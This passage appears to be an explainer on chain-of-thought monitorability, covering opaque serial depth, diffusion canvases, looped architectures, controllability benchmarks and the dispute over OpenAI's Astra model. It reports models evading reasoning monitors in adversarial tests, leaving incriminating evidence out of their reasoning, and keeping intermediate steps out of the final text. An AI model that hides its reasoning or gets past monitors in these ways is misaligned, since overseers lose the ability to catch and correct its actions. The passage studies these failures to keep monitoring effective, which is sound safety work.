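Anyone can read the tokens on a half-finished canvas, but it is less clear whether the mixtures can be read. Engels and colleagues simplified the mixtures by keeping only the tokens with a probability above 3 percent at each position and spreading the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on tests of maths, science and coding, so it evidently doesn't need the differences in probability among unlikely tokens for these tasks. However, the tokens that remained kept their exact probabilities, which could also carry some information.

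They then examined the remaining tokens, using 800 prompts from real users. Even after the first step, more than 85 percent were guesses at the final text, meaning that they matched or resembled the final token at that position or one within ten positions of it. This is a generous standard, since a common word like "the" will often appear within ten positions by chance. Still, the result suggests that most of what passes between steps is a draft of the answer rather than a separate line of thought.

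Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a more general reason to count such states as readable. Developers usually train a diffusion model by running one step on a corrupted text and comparing the result with the original, so every intermediate state is an attempt at human text. They add that this argument fails if training runs several steps before judging the result, because the intermediate states then only have to be useful to later steps. DiffusionGemma's second stage of training rewards output quality and teaches the model to finish in fewer steps, so the argument seems weaker for this model than for diffusion models in general.

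Under Redwood's rule, DiffusionGemma counts as opaque because it takes in mixtures that pretraining never gave a meaning. Diffusion models that pass on only tokens, such as LLaDA, count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues are uneasy about calling these models readable, since they expect people to find a canvas that changes all over at once much harder to follow than a sentence that grows one word at a time.

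In one experiment, Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800 and told it to give the answer first. At step 4, the canvas had 9 as the answer, which would be right if 400 itself counted. Over the next three steps, the model filled in the reasoning after the answer and changed the 9 to an 8. Someone who saw only the finished text might think the model had reached its answer before reasoning about it, when the opposite was closer to the truth.

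In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. When it succeeded, it often wrote the 3 first, worked out the later terms, and only then replaced the 3 with "Gold". The model needed that 3 to get the later terms right, but the final text doesn't contain it. A monitor would have to read the intermediate canvases to find it, and reading every canvas would take much more compute than reading only the final text.

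Even a full set of readable canvases can leave the reasoning unclear. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one canvas contains "the answer is 8" and the next contains "the answer is 7". A reader can see that the answer changed but not why. A written chain of thought usually gives a reason, because models learned to write it from people who explained their reasons.

On the public part of OpenAI's monitorability tests, DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4, even though it wrote less reasoning. But those responses spanned many canvases, and the model works much like an ordinary one from one canvas to the next, so this is weak evidence about reasoning inside a single canvas, where the extra opaque depth would be. If future models use much larger canvases, they could fit a whole argument into one.

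### Unused depth, width and garbled text

Opaque depth sets an upper limit on what a model could do between readable steps, but a trained model may use very little of it. Coconut models, for example, rarely needed their continuous thoughts on logic problems. A model can also get better at silent reasoning while its opaque depth stays the same, so measuring depth can't replace testing what the model can do without a chain of thought.

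The measure also ignores how much computation happens in parallel. A model that evaluates a hundred options side by side at filler positions has the same opaque depth as one that evaluates a single option. Sheffield and colleagues are more worried about large groups of agents. If a company already used agents that reason in long chains of vectors, letting them exchange vectors instead of text might add little to the depth but would hide far more of the work. They propose a second measure, the largest amount of arithmetic that any group of models can do with no readable text in between. Ordinary growth in model size also raises this amount quickly, so the measure would mainly help to spot very large jumps.

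Garbled text is the most practical problem because it can happen without a change in design. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking for it with a rewording test similar to the one Lanham and colleagues ran. If people concluded from such a test that a 100-layer model's tokens were no longer readable, its opaque depth over 1,000 tokens would rise from 100 layers to 100,100. Sheffield and colleagues considered including this check in their definition but decided against it because a company can run it only after training.

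Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* uses opaque serial depth more narrowly, as a starting point for identifying designs that could allow much more hidden reasoning. Companies would publish their criteria for identifying such designs. If a design met those criteria, the company would have to rely on stress tests to show that people can still monitor the model, and it would state in advance what evidence it would accept.

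## What is known of frontier models

Anyone can count the layers of an open model such as Gemma 3, but the companies that build the strongest models mostly keep their designs secret. Outsiders learn about unwritten computation in those models from press reports, staff remarks and the companies' own tests. Most of this information is about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026.

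### What OpenAI has said about Astra's design

At the start of that month, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that Astra used recurrent depth, and that this improved its performance but meant less of its thinking would be visible. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that OpenAI loops only part of the model.

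OpenAI has come close to confirming this. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, and several other OpenAI researchers complained that the article had caused undue alarm. According to Kahn, they said they had limited how much looping the model uses so that its reasoning stays legible, which implies that the model does loop. Pachocki promised more details later, but in December *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" looped.

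Pachocki did give one number. He said that the depth of the computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI never published GPT-4's depth either, so Astral Codex Ten assumes 120 layers for the sake of argument, which would allow Astra up to 240. Very different designs fit under that limit:

- 120 layers that all run twice, for 240 in total.
- 60 layers that all run four times, also for 240.
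- 100 layers, of which a block of 40 runs four times, for 220.

The blog's guess is two to four loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses three or four, assuming the model has somewhat fewer distinct layers than GPT-4. Pachocki's number also doesn't settle whether the loops share a cache. If they do, the unwritten chain could grow with every token.

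If the number covers everything between two written tokens, it is unremarkable. Sheffield and colleagues estimated that ordinary growth in training compute deepens models by about 22 percent a year. At that rate, depth would have doubled without any loops in the three and a half years between GPT-4 and Astra. But the comparison with GPT-4 may understate the most recent increase. If OpenAI's models just before Astra had half as many layers as GPT-4, the company could have quadrupled their depth in one release and still stayed within a factor of two of GPT-4.

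### A less informative chain of thought

OpenAI found in tests that Astra is harder to monitor. When the model misbehaves, its chain of thought contains less incriminating information than before, The Stack reports, citing OpenAI. The reasoning is often shorter and more often omits evidence that a monitor needs. OpenAI also ran adversarial tests, in most of which it told the model to try to evade monitors that read its reasoning. Astra could sometimes do so, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better at it in some tests, according to the blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

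OpenAI says the decline goes along with Astra's ability to do tasks without first putting them into words. Korbak and colleagues' argument would lead us to expect this, since a model has to write out only what it can't do silently. OpenAI also reports no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. It therefore thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That is reasonable, though a good private code would be designed to be hard to detect.

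Astra looks better in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra produced about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI compares it with. But if the flags come partly from reading the model's reasoning, a model that writes less of its reasoning would get fewer of them even if it behaved just as badly.

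OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit". As Gizmodo points out, OpenAI didn't say how it might define the limit. Without a definition, outsiders can't tell how close Astra or its successor has come to it.

### How well models control their own reasoning

One of the measurements that worsened is CoT controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about the form and content of its chain of thought. In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI and several universities released CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks for measuring it. A model might have to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instructions.

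OpenAI was interested in this because a model that can change its reasoning in response to being monitored could appear safer than it is. Following an instruction to avoid a word is only a stand-in for that behavior, but a model that isn't trying to hide anything will still try to follow the instruction, so the test can measure ability separately from motive.

The study covered 13 models, and its results were reassuring at the time. Accounts agree that the lowest score was 0.1 percent but differ on the highest. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* gives about 15.4 percent, while The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives 36.1 percent, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most models scored below 10 percent, and the same models scored between 37.8 and 69.3 percent when the instructions applied to their final output. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR",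 used it several times, wrote that this was a mistake, and then used it four more times.

Larger open-weight models had more control than smaller ones. Longer reasoning and harder problems reduced control, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers cut it by more than a factor of ten. Telling a model it was being monitored raised its score by up to four percentage points. The researchers also searched for prompts that would raise the score further, but the gains hardly carried over to new types of instruction.

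Since then, OpenAI has reported the score for its new models:

| Model | Length of reasoning | Chains that follow the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 60.9% |

The first two rows aren't comparable with the rest because they cover different lengths of reasoning, and longer reasoning is harder to control. Ten thousand characters of English are roughly 2,500 tokens. The last three rows use the same range of lengths, and the score rises almost tenfold from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and almost fourfold from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. Astra controls its reasoning about as well as the models in the March study controlled their final outputs.

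Comparing chains of equal length may understate the change. If Astra needs fewer tokens for a given problem, its 1,000-token chains come from harder problems than GPT-5.5's do, and control should be more difficult on harder problems.

A high score shows that a model can follow such instructions, not that it hides anything. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors. Leaving out one word is also much easier than leaving out a plan that the model has to work through in writing.

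### What makes reasoning harder to monitor

On 10 November 2026, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an attempt to explain these changes. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), including Pachocki, examined how four parts of a model's development affect no-CoT capability and CoT controllability, two proxies for monitorability, in models ranging from GPT-5 to Astra.

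For no-CoT capability, the study relates each base model's perplexity to a time horizon like the one Greenblatt used in January, draganover reports. The four effects are:

| Part of development | Effect |
|---|---|
| Pretraining that lowers base-model perplexity | Better no-CoT reasoning |
| Some changes of architecture | Better no-CoT reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability |
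| Training on data that models generated | Can increase controllability |

The digit puzzle shows why both proxies are worth tracking. A model that can do three lookups silently needs to write only every third digit, but if it has little control over its reasoning, the digits it writes will probably be the real ones. A model that can do only one silent lookup has to write every digit, but with enough control over its reasoning, it could follow an instruction to write each digit one too high and still reach 7. A monitor could handle either model more easily than a model with both abilities.

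The finding on reinforcement learning seems to contradict the March study, in which such training sharply reduced control, but both may be right. The March result came from training on problems with checkable answers, where models aren't rewarded for how their reasoning reads. OpenAI also trains its products with other rewards, including for following instructions, and a model that learns to follow instructions more strictly in its answers might start to do so in its reasoning. Wang and colleagues also claim only that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, not that it always does.

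Model-generated data could work in a similar way. The models in the March study could often control their final outputs but rarely their reasoning, as if the skill didn't extend to the scratchpad. A model trained on many examples of machine reasoning might learn to write reasoning in any style, as it can with other kinds of text. Researchers could test this guess by training otherwise identical models with and without such examples.

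Wang and colleagues call both proxies imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. This conclusion is more credible because OpenAI relies heavily on such monitoring and had good reason to prefer a different answer. OpenAI's statements that its new architecture is not to blame lack this added credibility.

### Perplexity and silent reasoning

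The link with perplexity is the most worrying of the four, because the purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p over all the tokens in a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of log-perplexity.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published later in November, Pachocki gives figures for several of the company's models, measured on its internal codebase. The last column below assumes natural logarithms and converts each figure into a typical probability for the right token (the geometric mean):

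| Log-perplexity | What appeared at that level | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4: productive chain-of-thought reasoning | 40% |
| 0.76 | A later model: groundbreaking results in mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Not yet reached | about 50% |

Lowering a model's perplexity should improve its silent reasoning, because a base model has to predict each token of existing text in a single forward pass, and people often write down results without showing how they got them. To predict the number after "36 + 59 =" in a document, the model has to do the addition in its layers. The last improvements in prediction presumably come from the tokens that are hardest to work out this way. Pachocki notes that written reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity.

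Draganover collects independent evidence that base-model perplexity correlates strongly with how well the finished models perform without a chain of thought. Draganover also claims that better perplexity reliably increases this ability. A correlation across successive models can't establish that, because newer models also tend to be larger, use different data and designs, and get more post-training. But together with the mechanism, the correlation makes a causal link likely.

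OpenAI's models would make a good test of whether silent reasoning can improve much without better perplexity. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3. If silent reasoning in OpenAI's models improved a lot during that period, something other than better perplexity must explain it. Greenblatt found that the silent time horizon of leading models doubled about every nine months, but those models came from several companies, so his trend doesn't show how much OpenAI's models improved.

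The flat stretch might also be partly an artefact. OpenAI moved to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o, and the blog post mentions a concern that the figures aren't corrected for this. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer tokens, so each token carries more of the total uncertainty. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and a log-perplexity of 0.91. If a new vocabulary covers it in 900 tokens and the model predicts the text equally well, the log-perplexity rises to 1.01. An uncorrected chart would then understate progress. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve results from how it measured perplexity, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out text to measure on.

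Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that nobody would cross until monitoring reaches a specific milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He expects that in the next range, 0.68 to 0.70, models will gain new abilities that nobody can name in advance and become more aware of being tested, and the main methods for auditing alignment will degrade further. He also thinks AI systems could produce a rush of pretraining improvements as early as 2027, and doubts that alignment and monitoring research would keep up.

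One difficulty, he acknowledges, is that nobody knows the lowest achievable perplexity. Some uncertainty in text is irreducible, and near that floor a small drop in perplexity means a large gain in ability. If the floor were 0.60, going from 0.99 to 0.93 would remove 15 percent of the avoidable error, while going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38 percent. A limit set slightly too high could therefore allow a very large gain in ability.

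A perplexity limit would address only part of the monitoring problem. It would restrain the silent reasoning that comes from better pretraining, but not controllability, which OpenAI's study ties to reinforcement learning and model-generated data. It might also miss some of the effect of architecture, since draganover argues that designs such as loops can increase silent reasoning further. A company could stay within the agreed perplexity limit and still release a model that is much harder to monitor than its last one.

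### The dispute over recurrent depth

Pachocki agrees that monitoring could become more difficult, but says that the reasons don't depend on architecture changes like those in Astra. Astral Codex Ten explains his side with the example of a model that needs 1,000 layers of processing to come up with a harmful plan. If the model can apply only 100 layers before it has to write something down, a monitor gets several chances to catch the plan. The number of layers between one written token and the next matters, regardless of whether the model stores them all or uses some of them twice. Nobody objected when OpenAI went from 48 layers in GPT-2 to 96 in GPT-3.

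This is right as a claim about what a model can compute. The blog also reports an estimate by Fable, one of Anthropic's models, that doubling depth with loops would give 0.03 of a model generation's improvement, while doubling it with separate layers would give 0.25. A language model's guess is poor evidence, though Zhu and colleagues found that separate layers did better on average across benchmarks.

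But loops also did much better on long nested arithmetic, in tests on small models trained for one task. Still, monitoring relies on long chains of dependent steps appearing in the text, so a small average gain could accompany a larger gain in the silent reasoning that matters most for monitoring. Models of equal depth are therefore not necessarily equally easy to monitor.

Pachocki's other claim, that different causes matter more, has better support. Controllability rose almost tenfold between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which came before the model in The Information's report. Unless Sol also has loops, something else caused that jump, and the November study offers two explanations. Tomek Korbak, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, likewise said publicly that monitorability fell because the models had become more intelligent. His explanation fits Raschka's point that stronger models need fewer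 tokens for the same problem.

OpenAI also said it was confident that Astra's architecture had not caused the decline. That claim is hard to reconcile with its later study. OpenAI reports that the decline is associated with silent reasoning ability, and Wang and colleagues report that some architectural changes improve that ability. The claim and these findings could both be true if Astra's loops had only a small effect or if the changes that mattered in the study were different ones. To settle the question, one could train two models on the same data to the same perplexity, only one of them with loops, and compare how well monitors do on each.

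Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs Guidelight AI Standards, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Under the rule Sheffield and colleagues proposed, a modest number of loops with separate caches raises a model's depth score without making its written tokens count as opaque. If the apparent reading of Pachocki's number is correct, Astra moved towards the line by that standard but did not cross it.

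Peter Wildeford, policy director at the AI Policy Network, called the use of recurrent depth "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on the models' chains of thought to work out what happened in the July attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI plans to rely on them to prevent another. Astra's results support his worry about losing this evidence, though they don't show that loops are the cause. METR also had the messages the agents sent each other, which would still be in words even if each model used loops internally.

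Several of the experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody could read any of the reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of advanced AI, pressed Pachocki on what would happen if OpenAI itself went no further. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research was among those who feared that OpenAI had started a race towards ever more recurrence.

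Ryan Greenblatt raised questions about this that evidence could answer, including whether a company could get a better model by adding more loops. He would be far less concerned if Astra has only a few loops and adding more wouldn't help this design much.

Results from open models so far suggest that looping many times brings little benefit. Nanbeige's developers stopped at two passes because more added little, and Ouro did worse with eight than with four. Astral Codex Ten notes that each extra loop also makes every token more expensive, so a user with a fixed budget gets fewer tokens of reasoning, and at some point the extra loops aren't worth the lost tokens. The blog adds that nobody can yet train a model to loop until it has solved a whole problem, because models learn to reason step by step from human text.

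These are good reasons to doubt that the number of loops will grow a hundredfold soon, but they are obstacles of cost and technique that many people are working to remove. Huginn, for example, kept improving at maths and coding as it ran more loops. The critics want a norm that would still hold if more loops became profitable, and a norm is easiest to agree on while developers give up little by following it.

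It is harder to say whether Astra set the precedent. Nanbeige's developers had already described their looped model openly. Google released DiffusionGemma in June, and its design is opaque under Redwood's rule, while Astra's probably isn't. But Nanbeige's model and DiffusionGemma are small open models, and a flagship from OpenAI surely influences competitors more. On other flagships, Astral Codex Ten remarks that Anthropic could have built an ordinary model with 180 layers without anyone outside the company knowing. Anthropic has released perplexity scores for its models, but Kokotajlo said that OpenAI's disclosure went further.

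Pachocki also says developers can strengthen monitoring. The extra training stage that Anwar and colleagues tested is one candidate. It improved the predictions of both probes on hidden states and monitors that read the text, but they tried it only on open models. A developer could also decode the hidden state after every loop and give the result to the monitor, although on Huginn the decoded output varied between digits and nonsense depending on the layer and the lens.

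Outsiders could judge the claims about depth much better if companies stated depth as a multiple of a public model's, as Sheffield and colleagues suggest. "Within a factor of two of GPT-4" is a relative measure, but GPT-4's depth is also secret.
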